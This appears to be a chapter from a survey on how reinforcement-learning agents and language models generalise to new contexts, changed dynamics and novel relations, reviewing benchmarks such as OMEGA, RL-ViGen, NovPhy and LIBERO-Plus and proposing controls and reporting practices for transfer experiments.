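Two benchmarks are designed to control more precisely what is new to a language model. The first, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), generates mathematics problems from 40 templates and distinguishes three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a harder problem, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Compositional generalisation combines methods learned separately. Transformative generalisation requires a different method from the one that worked in training.

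Their example of the third kind is a counting problem. In training, the model might count the five-letter words it can form from three Cs, two As and two Ts. It can do this by taking each possible number of Cs as a separate case. In the test, it has to count the words of length n that it can form from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Working through the cases is now laborious, but there is a shortcut. With unlimited copies, there would be 3ⁿ words. Only the three words that repeat a single letter throughout need more than n − 1 copies of it, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, which is 240 for n = 5.

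After fine-tuning, Qwen models improved notably on exploratory problems, to a limited extent on compositional ones, and little or not at all on transformative ones. These categories don't correspond to the three kinds of change considered so far. An exploratory test is an extrapolation, and a compositional test is a new combination. A transformative test needs no new relation and changes no rule, since letters and words behave as before. The model has to use facts it already has in a different way, and pretraining may well have included the shortcut of subtracting the impossible cases, because it is a standard technique.

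The same kinds of generalisation appear in DELTA, a programming benchmark from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its Manufactoria section comes closest to a task that is absent from pretraining. It adapts a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. Solutions to the original game existed only as pictures, and the researchers wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for solving them.

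They concentrated on one family of puzzles, in which the factory has to accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B could not solve these even with 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. They therefore first rewarded it for each test tape its program handled correctly, then switched to rewarding complete solutions once it occasionally found them. For about 450 further steps, it solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it went on to solve all the test puzzles.

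This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something it couldn't do before, although the test puzzles belonged to the same family as the 742 training puzzles. It is weaker evidence that everything in the task was new. Sun, Cao and colleagues compare the game's logic to finite-state automata, machines that read symbols one at a time and change state according to fixed rules. Computing textbooks describe them at length. The language and the puzzles were unseen in both senses, but the model had probably already encountered the idea of a machine that tracks how much of a pattern it has read.

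In BouncingSim, another part of DELTA, the model writes a program that predicts where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. The exploratory test uses smaller containers, in which the ball hits the walls more often. In the compositional test, the model trains on rotating containers and rotating objects separately, then must simulate both together. Reinforcement learning transferred well to these tests, though less so as the problems became more complex, and the transformative test was much harder. The success with combined skills contrasts with OMEGA. This is perhaps because a program can often handle the two kinds of rotation in separate parts, while OMEGA uses combinations chosen so that one method can't simply follow the other.

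Sun, Cao and colleagues describe the transformative test as having qualitatively different dynamics, but their example is a ball that starts in a special position and repeats the same path forever, for instance straight up and down. Under the definition used here, that is a new starting state. The ball still obeys the same laws of motion and collision, so the poor results don't show that models fail when the dynamics change. DELTA could be used to test this, because one of its problem families adds gravity. An experimenter could train a model only on problems without gravity and then state in the prompt that gravity acts on the ball. The transition law would then be absent from the reinforcement learning data but common in the pretraining data. To test a law absent from both, the experimenter would have to invent a force that no textbook describes.

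## Whether success under one change predicts success under another

An agent's score under one kind of change could predict how much of its skill it will keep under another, or only which training method will do better. Suppose method A loses 20 per cent of its score under one change and 70 per cent under another, while method B loses 60 and 90 per cent. The ranking is the same under both changes, but A's first loss is a poor forecast of its second. To check either kind of prediction, an experimenter has to test the same methods under several changes.

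### New colours and new camera angles

In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared how well methods for learning from images handle different kinds of change. The agents trained in one fixed scene and then faced altered scenes without further learning, on tasks ranging from driving to controlling a robot hand. Yuan and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, and no method did best on every task and every kind of change.

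Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed some of these results as relative losses. An agent that succeeds 86 per cent of the time in its training scene and 60 per cent in the altered scene has lost 26 of its 86 percentage points, a relative loss of 30 per cent. The table covers Adroit, in which a simulated hand opens a door, uses a hammer and turns a pen, with both changes at the harder of two settings.

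| Method | How it prepares for new images | Success in training | Loss, new colours | Loss, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | Uses a network pretrained on photographs | 86% | 30% | 81% |
| SRM | Removes random frequencies from training images | 67% | 45% | 81% |
| SVEA | Trains on altered copies of each image | 51% | 55% | 81% |
| SGQN | Learns which pixels matter and masks the rest | 89% | 64% | 43% |
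| CURL | Learns to match altered copies of the same image | 86% | 99% | 73% |
| VRL3 | Takes no special measures | 90% | 100% | 76% |

PIE-G kept the most skill under new colours and the least under a new camera. The rank correlation between the two columns of losses, on a scale from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones, is −0.77, so the order nearly reverses. But three of the camera losses are within a percentage point of each other, and ranking the methods by their success rates in the altered scenes instead gives a correlation of only −0.26. With six methods, neither figure is strong evidence of a true reversal, but both count against the ranking carrying over.

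A method may do well on one test and worse on another because it prepares an agent for certain differences between images, and the new test may involve others. Yuan and colleagues attribute SGQN's result to its masks, which make it attend to the shapes of objects and their relative positions. PIE-G's pretrained network picks out fine detail, which helps the hand when colours change.

### When the component label is a poor guide

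The Adroit tests also included a moving video background. Wibowo and colleagues treat the new colours, which are fixed, as a change to the initial state and the moving background as a change to the transition dynamics. But the two changes had similar effects. At the harder setting, PIE-G lost 35 per cent with the moving background, SRM 49, SVEA 61 and SGQN 64. These four methods are in the same order as under new colours, and each method's loss is within six percentage points of its loss there.

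The similarity makes sense because both changes mainly affect what the agent sees. A moving background changes the transition law if the state includes the background, but it doesn't change how the hand responds to a command. Success under these changes is therefore no evidence that an agent could cope when an action has a new result, such as a step that covers two cells.

The driving simulator CARLA shows the opposite problem. Wibowo and colleagues assign both its weather and its road layouts to the initial state, but agents responded very differently to changes in weather than to changes in layout. The table gives average returns for four of the seven methods.

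| Method | Training | Easy weather | Hard weather | New roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 90 | 98 | 22 | 3 |
| SRM | 92 | 90 | 45 | 13 |
| PIE-G | 90 | 57 | 22 | 12 |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 | 23 | 16 |

SVEA gained 8 per cent in easy weather and lost 96 per cent on new roads, where agents trained on highways had to drive through tunnels, roundabouts and narrow streets. Calling SVEA "robust to changes in the initial state" would fit the weather result but badly misdescribe its performance on new roads. Yuan and colleagues argue that new road layouts affect more than the starting state, because changes to the structure of a scene also alter the available actions and the transition probabilities.

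New weather and new roads are both new contexts in the terms used here, since the car obeys the same physics. But new weather mostly leaves the correct steering unchanged, whereas a roundabout requires manoeuvres that a highway never does. Part of the loss on new roads may also come from the weather, because Yuan and colleagues tested new roads in heavy rain at sunset. Unless the agents had trained in similar conditions, the test can't separate the two effects. Hard weather alone reduced SVEA's return by 76 per cent.

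DrQ, an earlier method for learning from images, had the highest return on new roads, and its return fell the least there, by 58 per cent. This may not reflect skill, because its return was already low in training, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to choose its actions in much the same way whatever the image showed. Such an agent would be little affected by a change in the view.

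All these losses are approximate, because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published learning curves, averaging the last tenth of training, and had no matched test in the original scene. SVEA's 8 per cent gain might therefore not be a real gain. Wibowo and colleagues also made the assignments to components themselves.

### The same commands with a different arm

One test in RL-ViGen comes closer to changed dynamics. Agents learned to control one model of robot arm and then had to control two others. The commands had the same meaning, but an arm with different joints can move differently in response. The table compares this test with one that kept the original arm and changed the background.

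| Method | Loss, new background | Loss, new arm |
|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 30% | 76% |
| SGQN | 38% | 75% |
| SRM | 40% | 78% |
| SVEA | 40% | 76% |
| CURL | 87% | 82% |
| DrQ | 88% | 78% |
| DrQ-v2 | 90% | 84% |

The ranking of methods carried over to some extent from the new background to the new arm, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The four methods designed to cope with visual change took the top four places in both tests. But their advantage nearly disappeared with the new arm, where losses spanned only 9 points, compared with 60 for the new background. Even an agent that handled the new background well would lose about three-quarters of its return with the new arm.

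The new arms look different as well as moving differently, so the small remaining advantage may come entirely from the methods' tolerance of unfamiliar images. An experimenter could separate the two effects by making the new arm look like the old one, or by keeping the old arm and changing only how far it moves in response to each command.

### Equal noise is not equal difficulty

The result of comparing two changes also depends on how strong each change is. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, then added random noise to either the agents' observations or their actions. Wibowo and colleagues compile the returns.

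| Noise in the test | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,751 | – |
| Observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| Observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| Actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

Wibowo and colleagues point out that equal standard deviations don't make disturbances to actions and observations equally strong. The results therefore don't establish that PPO copes better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations. The observations include speeds as well as joint angles in radians, for which 0.10 is about six degrees. A motor command runs from −1 to 1, so 0.10 is a twentieth of its range, and there is no natural way to convert between these quantities.

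An experimenter could use a reference method to match the difficulty of two settings. For example, they could reduce the observation noise until PPO lost 34 per cent, the same as with action noise of 0.10, and then run a second method at both settings. If the second method lost 20 per cent with one kind of noise and 60 per cent with the other, the difference would reflect how the two methods respond, because PPO lost the same amount at both settings.

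Some of the loss also comes from the task becoming harder, because even an ideal agent can't run as well when its motors respond unpredictably. Gu and colleagues trained some agents with the noise from the start. Performance fell as the noise increased, particularly in agents trained without it. The agents trained with noise are a fairer standard for judging how much skill failed to transfer.

Noise in the rewards had a different effect, but in this experiment the noise was present only during training. Agents trained with noise of 0.10 did 18 per cent better than the baseline, and those trained with 0.15 did 10 per cent better. These results show how noisy rewards affected learning, but not how a trained policy copes with a changed reward.

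### Five changes in one grid

In the experiments above, the agents could not learn after the change. Wibowo and colleagues also tested adaptation, in a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. They compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN) and with A2C, which, like PPO, learns from recent experience. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one of their five components and let the agent continue learning. They found no earlier study that had changed each of these components within one environment while the agent was still interacting with it. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

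| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Success before the change* | *0.96* | *0.81* | *0.73* |
| Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Obstacles move one cell per step | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Rewards and penalties change size | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Coarser rounding of the network's outputs | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

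The lower rows of the table give success at the end of training. DQN recovered best when the obstacles began to move, but the same change harmed PPO most. PPO had the highest final success with the shifted view, where DQN did poorly. No method came first in every row. For each change, the method with the highest final success also came first on the adaptation score that Wibowo and colleagues calculate.

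DQN finished more than 30 points behind A2C with a new starting side, which is a new context, and more than 45 points ahead of it with moving obstacles, which are changed dynamics. Someone who tested only new starting positions would therefore have chosen A2C, the worse of the two for moving obstacles.

That conclusion is limited to these two changes. Each component changed in only one way, and moving obstacles may differ from another change to the dynamics, such as a step that covers two cells, as much as weather differs from road layout in CARLA. The runs also varied widely, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between methods are small compared with this variation. Gaps of a few points are therefore not worth interpreting, though the 51-point gap between DQN and PPO with moving obstacles is much larger.

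The methods were also at different stages of learning when the change came. DQN was already succeeding 96 per cent of the time, while PPO was still improving. PPO's rise from 0.73 to 0.90 with a shifted view may therefore include progress it would have made anyway, as well as any recovery from the change. To account for this, each method also had runs without any change, and every changed condition did worse than these runs when averaged over all of training.

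The experiment provides very little evidence about zero-shot transfer. Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate effect of a change by comparing success just before it with success in the first episode after it, but their success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes. One episode can move that average by at most 0.02, even if the agent goes from certain success to certain failure. DQN's average fell by exactly 0.02 when the starting side changed, the largest fall possible, so all five runs must have failed their first episode from the new side. A better test would fix the weights at the change and run many episodes.

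### Eight novelties in Angry Birds

None of these changes requires the agent to deal with an unfamiliar relation. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) appears to fill this gap, because it has one novelty for each of the eight SAIL-ON levels, including relations. Its tests use a copy of Angry Birds, a game where the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The researchers applied each novelty to five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling an object into a pig or making an object fall on a pig, which gave 40 combinations.

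The learning agents first trained on ordinary levels of one kind, then played a series in which the novelty appeared partway through and stayed for 40 levels. DQN had a fixed version and an adaptive version, which added a component for learning from the new levels. The relational agent used the kind of network that Zambaldi and colleagues had tested in Box-World. The table gives the percentage of levels passed in the second half of the novel series, averaged over the five kinds of problem.

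| SAIL-ON level | Novelty | People | DQN, fixed | DQN, adaptive | Relational, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pig or block in a new colour | 95 | 65 | 79 | 80 |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 6 | 73 | 67 |
| Actions | A familiar updraught gets stronger | 78 | 7 | 56 | 63 |
| Relations | Slingshot on the right, not the left | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 75 | 72 |
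| Environments | Gravity pulls upwards | 92 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goals | The updraught pushes down instead | 78 | 7 | 45 | 54 |
| Events | A storm follows the first bird | 76 | 27 | 21 | 20 |

Success under one novelty was a poor predictor of success under another. Adaptive DQN passed 79 per cent of levels with a new colour and 1 per cent with inverted gravity. It passed 56 per cent with a stronger updraught, even though this and inverted gravity are both changes in dynamics. Adaptation didn't always help, as both adaptive agents did slightly worse than their fixed versions with the storm.

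All 11 agents that Gamage and colleagues tested scored zero at the relations level, where people had their best result. By the definitions used here, that level tests a new context, so the scores don't show that the agents can't handle novel relations. Aiming already depends on whether objects are to the left or right of each other, and a slingshot to the right of a pig is the same arrangement as a pig to the left of a slingshot. The test reverses the positions in this familiar relation and keeps the laws of motion the same.

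Gamage and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the adaptive agents' failure. These agents choose a target, and a separate planner calculates the shot. The planner was designed for ordinary levels and doesn't learn, so an agent can't correct it by choosing targets differently. The same planner explains the failure with inverted gravity. It may not be the only obstacle, though, because an agent that ignored the planner and picked release points at random on both sides of the slingshot also scored zero at the relations level. That agent passed 3 per cent with inverted gravity.

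The interactions level is closer to a test of a novel relation. Round wooden objects repel each other and attract everything else, and ordinary levels contain no such forces. These forces also change the dynamics, so the test confounds the two kinds of change, as with the lock that began to depend on size. The adaptive agents did better here than people. But they may have learned only which shot works, because all the levels in a series come from the same template and need the same kind of solution. The relational network had no advantage over DQN, scoring 72 per cent against 75.

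People also had much less practice. They played only four novel levels in each series and were scored on the last two, whereas the agents played 40 and were scored on the last 20. After four levels, neither adaptive agent had matched people's performance. The experimenters also told the learning agents when the novelty began, while people had to notice it for themselves.

### Crossing relation, context and dynamics

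RL-ViGen and the five-change grid compare new contexts with changes in dynamics but do not test novel relations. NovPhy tests novel relations only in combination with changed dynamics. To compare all three, an experimenter would need to change each one separately and in every combination.

The ball-and-box room could support such a test. It has two layouts (square and L-shaped), two goals (ball left of the box and ball above it) and two step lengths (one cell and two cells). These combine into eight conditions, one of which is used for training. As in the earlier tests, pictures of the goal replace written instructions, routes are equally long where possible, and every room has a solution.

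The combined conditions would show whether the difficulties interact. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the training condition, 72 per cent in the L-shaped room and 45 per cent with two-cell steps. It keeps 80 per cent of its success under the first change and 50 per cent under the second. If the two losses are independent, it should keep 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent under both, a success rate of 36 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent would mean that each change makes the other harder to handle. For example, an agent that stops short in an unfamiliar room may be unable to tell whether it hit a wall or misjudged its step.

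Testing whether rankings carry over would also require more training methods than the grid experiment had. Three methods have only six possible orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them identically one time in six. Six methods have 720 possible orders, so a close match between two tests would be much less likely to happen by chance.

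## What a transfer result supports

An average score over many test levels may not support any conclusion about a particular kind of change. If 80 per cent of the levels in a test suite put the agent in a new context and the rest require a novel relation, an agent could solve 80 per cent of the levels without solving any that require a novel relation.

| | Success in new contexts | Success with novel relations | Average |
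|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| Agent B | 78% | 78% | 78% |

Agent A's average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 = 78 per cent, the same as B's, although A nearly always fails when the relation is new. In this suite, an agent that averages 78 per cent could have any score on novel relations, from 0 per cent (with 97.5 per cent in new contexts) to 100 per cent (with 72.5 per cent in new contexts). The average also depends on the mix of levels. If half of them required a novel relation, A would average 52.5 per cent and B would still average 78 per cent.

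An overall score on a robot benchmark can also hide a weakness to one kind of change. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It altered a set of simulated tasks in seven ways, for example by changing the lighting or moving the camera. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 69.6 per cent of the altered tasks overall. Its success rate was 93.3 per cent with new background textures but only 31.9 per cent when the robot arm started in a different pose, its lowest for any of the seven changes. A related model with extra training on varied scenes scored 79.5 per cent overall but only 30.3 per cent with different arm poses. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model, LaST₀, which scored 73.2 per cent overall and 36.3 per cent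 with different arm poses.

This average weights each kind of change by its number of tasks. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) lists 1,599 tasks with a changed camera and 1,076 with a changed background, so camera changes count about one and a half times as much as background changes, though nothing about real robots justifies that ratio.

### Testing every combination

Scoring each kind of change separately solves the problem of averages, but it doesn't show how the changes combine. The ball-and-box test with two rooms, two goals and two step lengths can show this. The scores below are invented, and each is the percentage of episodes in which the agent succeeds.

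| Goal | Square room, one-cell steps | L-shaped room, one-cell steps | Square room, two-cell steps | L-shaped room, two-cell steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball left of the box | 90 | 81 | 72 | 36 |
| Ball above the box | 54 | 49 | 43 | 22 |

The top left cell is the training condition. Comparing it with each cell that differs in one respect shows the effect of that change alone. The agent keeps 90 per cent of its success in the L-shaped room, 80 per cent with two-cell steps and 60 per cent with the novel relation.

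Each score in the bottom row is about 60 per cent of the one above it, so the experimenter can report a single figure for the effect of the novel relation. The effect of the room depends on the steps. The L-shaped room cuts success from 90 to 81 per cent with one-cell steps, but from 72 to 36 per cent with two-cell steps. If the L-shaped room and two-cell steps had independent effects, the agent would succeed 90 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 64.8 per cent of the time when both occur. It succeeds only 36 per cent of the time, so the two changes interact, and a single figure for the effect of the room would be misleading.

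An experimenter who ran only the training condition and the condition with all three changes would see a fall from 90 to 22 but could not tell how much each change contributed. Adding the changes one at a time doesn't solve this, because the L-shaped room would produce a drop of 9 points if it were added first, but 36 points if it were added after the longer steps.

Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale. The novel relation lowers the score by 36 points in the training room but by only 14 in the L-shaped room with two-cell steps. An analyst who compares these differences would report an interaction, while one who compares proportions would not. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the scores.

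Fei and colleagues used a measure that agrees with the proportional rule. Suppose an experimenter runs equal numbers of episodes with neither of two changes, with each alone and with both, and then keeps only the successes. The measure is the covariance, among those successes, between the presence of one change and the presence of the other:

Δ = P(both | success) − P(first | success) × P(second | success)

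Δ is zero exactly when s₁₁ × s₀₀ = s₁₀ × s₀₁. Here s₀₀ is the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are the rates with only one change, and s₁₁ is the rate with both. In the invented table, the L-shaped room and the two-cell steps give Δ = −0.033, and a score of 64.8 instead of 36 would make Δ zero.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with 2,000 trials per condition and found consistently negative values when they combined changes in pairs. They conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable", which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one model in one simulator. They varied factors such as lighting, camera position and the arm's starting pose, so we can't infer from their result how a novel relation combines with changed dynamics.

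Detecting a small interaction takes many episodes. With 200 episodes, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and differences between training runs add to that uncertainty. Withholding one relation supports a claim about that relation only, so to make a claim about novel relations in general, an experimenter would have to withhold several in turn, training a new agent each time.

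### Other explanations for a failure

Even in a clean comparison, the agent may have scored 54 per cent on "above" because it cannot handle the relation or for some other reason.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacked a fact it needed | Give it the fact | Success rises |
| It did not perceive the objects | Set a trained goal with the same objects in the same places | It fails this too |
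| The plan was too long | Start the agent and objects close together | It succeeds only on short routes |
| It ignored the instruction | Change or remove the instruction, but keep the starting state | It behaves as before |
| The test is harder for any agent | Train another agent in the test condition | That agent also does poorly |

The missing fact matters most when the change is hidden. With the two identical levers, for example, no agent could do better than chance on its first pull.

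Fei and colleagues' results show why the instruction control is necessary. Rewriting the instructions did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, but on one group of tasks, leaving the instruction blank also barely changed its success. Coping with rewritten instructions therefore doesn't show that the model understood them. When "pick up the alphabet soup" was replaced with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the model tended to go for the original object. It had apparently learned which movement belonged to which scene, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could pick up the tomato sauce.

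The control for difficulty can be hard to interpret. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the video game Amidar in five ways and trained a separate agent on each version. Four of these agents earned 74 to 94 per cent of the reward the original agent earned in the original game. The fifth, trained with some enemies removed, earned only 14 per cent. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so training may have gone badly. Either way, that agent is a poor standard for judging how much the original agent lost when those enemies were removed.

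Human performance can provide another standard. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on changed versions of Atari games, designed mainly to be simpler than the originals. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road, and in the simpler version all the cars have stopped. In an online study of 15 games with one changed version each, people scored higher on the changed version in 13. IMPALA, the strongest of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. The people's higher scores make it unlikely that the changed games were just harder.

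The comparison favours people because they could learn during the test, while the agents' weights were fixed. People played the original game for about half an hour and then the changed one for 15 minutes. They also already knew that stopped cars are safe. The study is good evidence that the agents relied on details of the original games, but weaker evidence about how much better people are at zero-shot transfer.

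### Other explanations for a success

An agent can also succeed for a different reason than researchers assume. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can tell how high the ball is by watching the paddle. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents learned to do this and then did worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. While the opponent played normally, researchers could not tell from the score whether an agent was tracking the ball or the paddle.

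The ball-and-box test allows a similar shortcut when the goal is a picture. If the box is in the same cell in the picture and in the room, the agent can succeed with "above" by copying the ball's position from the picture, without using any relation. The experimenter can prevent this by placing the real box in a different cell from the pictured one, so that an agent that copies positions puts the ball in the wrong place.

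An experimenter can also remove an input to find out whether an agent relies on it. Several of Fei and colleagues' models, which received images from a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist, coped well with changed lighting. When both images were blacked out, success fell almost to zero, but with only the fixed camera blacked out, three models still succeeded 43 to 67 per cent of the time. Their tolerance of new lighting may therefore come mostly from the wrist camera's close view, which the lighting affects less, and a robot without that camera might lack that tolerance.

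For language agents, the same kind of control can be a small edit to a text. *MemHarness* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves advice from earlier episodes and decides whether it applies. To check that the agent compares situations in detail, the researchers had GPT-5.1 minimally edit 2,000 situations so that the retrieved advice no longer fitted. In one, the agent had accepted advice to search elsewhere when a drawer was empty. After the edit placed a mug in the drawer, the agent rejected the advice and took the mug. An experimenter should still check such edits by hand, because a language model may change more than it was asked to.

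Hidden overlap between training and test needs a different control, because it can produce the same test behaviour as transfer. If some training tasks may have required the relation, the experimenter can train a second agent without them and compare the two agents on the test.

### Changing the state to detect memorised behaviour

An agent can also succeed by repeating behaviour that worked from one starting point. In Amidar, the player moves along a grid, earning reward for each new line segment covered and avoiding five enemies. The game always starts in the same state, and in Witty and colleagues' version the enemies normally follow a fixed timetable. An agent that had memorised a good route could therefore score highly while largely ignoring where anything was.

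Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game that let them edit its underlying state. They used it as follows:

1. Choose one part of the state, such as the player's position.
2. Change it slightly before play begins, so that the agent starts in a valid situation it could never have reached in training.
3. Let the trained agent play from there without further learning.
4. Compare its reward with its reward from the normal start, and with that of an agent trained on the changed version.

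Changing one part of the state at a time shows which part the agent is sensitive to. Random moves or a human player can also put an agent in unfamiliar states, but then several parts differ at once.

In one case, marking a single segment as already covered cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though it put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. When the level began with a few segments covered or the player in a different position, the agent mostly stood still, and some episodes ended before it had covered any segments itself.

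They also compared the reward that the agent's network predicted with the reward the agent later earned. This helps to show whether a low score comes from the agent's mistakes or from a state that offers little reward. If a state offers no reward and the network predicts none, the low score is not the agent's mistake. From the normal start, the predictions were about right on average, but in the altered states they were always too high, so the difficulty of those states can't fully explain the low scores.

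The same method works in the middle of an episode. In the ball-and-box room, the experimenter could move the box to the other side after the agent picks up the ball. An agent that uses the box's position will change course, while one that has memorised a route will carry the ball to where the box used to be.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) moves an agent mid-episode to test whether it relies on memory. A floor tile at the start, either grass or sand, indicates whether the reward is to the right or the left. The agent could remember the tile, or it could move to one side immediately and keep going. Both strategies look the same in ordinary episodes. If the analyst moves the agent to the other side partway through, an agent that remembers the tile will turn back, while one that relied on its position will continue the wrong way.

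### Immediate loss and later recovery

An agent that performs well immediately after a change does not necessarily learn best afterwards. Witty and colleagues had some agents begin each training episode with up to 50 random moves, and those with the most random moves earned nearly twice as much reward in the altered states. The researchers then changed how the enemies moved and retrained the later layers of each network for 25 million steps. The agents that had explored more showed no consistent advantage.

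Wibowo and colleagues therefore measure the two separately. They rescale performance to a value Z between 0 and 1. The immediate shift impact is

Δ_shift = Z(first result after the change) − Z(last result before it)

In the table of invented results, success falls from 0.90 to 0.72 when steps change to two cells, an impact of −0.18. Measuring this impact requires a fresh block of episodes before the change and another after it, rather than a moving average.

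Their shift adaptation score (SAS) describes what happens as learning continues:

Z_final = Z_post − [(1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)] × (Z_post − Z_pre)

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)]

Z_pre and Z_post are average performance before and after the change, and Z_end is performance at the end. H is the length of the period after the change, T_rec is the time the agent takes to recover, and Δ_rec is its improvement from its lowest point to the end. Better performance increases the numerator, while slower recovery increases the denominator and so lowers the score.

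In the grid experiment, when the change was coarser rounding of the network's outputs, the A2C agents averaged Z_pre = 0.813, Z_post = 0.820, Z_end = 0.784, T_rec = 60 of 150 episodes and Δ_rec = 0.028. These values give Z_final = 0.819. The numerator is √(0.819 × 0.784) = 0.801 and the denominator is 1 + 0.4 × 0.972 × 0.216 = 1.084, so the score is 0.739. Wibowo and colleagues report 0.736 because they calculate a score for each of five runs and then average the scores.

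The PPO agents had almost the same score when the change was a shifted view, but their performance followed a very different course.

| | A2C, coarser rounding | PPO, shifted view |
|---|---|---|
| Average success before the change | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Lowest success after it | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Average success after it | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Success at the end | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Shift adaptation score | 0.736 | 0.733 |

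A2C and PPO are equal under this score, although A2C hardly changed while PPO fell by almost 20 points and finished well above its starting level. Someone who can't tolerate a period of failure would prefer A2C's pattern, while someone who cares only about the eventual result would prefer PPO's.

The definition of recovery is also a problem, because Wibowo and colleagues set the target at 0.90 for every method, but A2C's success before the change was 0.81. An A2C run that dipped and then returned to 0.81 would count as not having recovered. These examples support their recommendation to publish the separate measures along with the score.

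### Small losses from a low starting point

Relative loss can also make a weak agent look robust. An agent whose success rate falls from 10 to 9 per cent has lost 10 per cent of its score, while one that falls from 90 to 63 per cent has lost 30 per cent but still succeeds seven times as often. In easy weather on the CARLA driving test, DrQ lost 17 per cent and PIE-G lost 37 per cent, but PIE-G still had the higher return, at 57 compared with 32.

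Kirk and colleagues suggest that someone choosing between two methods for a new setting might prefer the one with the smaller gap between training and test scores, even if its test score is lower, because its performance should be more predictable. This makes sense if a small gap under one change implies a small gap under the next, but the robot-hand results show that this can fail. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap mainly to supplement test performance, for instance to separate methods with similar test scores.

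Relative loss can also understate a drop in performance if it ignores chance. If an agent chooses between two objects and its success rate falls from 60 to 55 per cent, it has lost only about 8 per cent of its original score, but half of its advantage over guessing, which would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Blüml and colleagues account for this by subtracting the score of a random agent, which they measure separately in the original and changed games.

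### What to report

Wibowo and colleagues ask researchers to state which component changed, by how much and when, and to include runs with no change for comparison. For the tests considered here, a reader also needs to know what the agent had to do in training.

A useful report would cover four things:

- **What changed.** This includes the size of the change and, for a novel relation, how the experimenter checked that no training task required it.
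- **What stayed fixed.** Readers need to know whether the objects, the transition law, the appearance of the room and the length of the routes matched training.
- **What the agent was told.** It might have received a written rule, a picture of the goal or the value of a parameter, or it might have had to discover the change.
- **How much test experience it had.** This means the number of attempts, whether memory carried over between them, and whether the weights changed.

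For the invented "above" result, the report could read: "We trained the agent to put a ball left or right of a box in a square room. It then put the ball above the box in 54 per cent of 200 episodes, compared with 90 per cent for the trained goal 'left of'. The room, the objects, the step length and the distribution of route lengths were the same as in training. No training task depended on vertical order. The agent saw a picture of the goal with the box in a different cell, had one attempt per episode, and started each episode with its memory cleared and its weights fixed."
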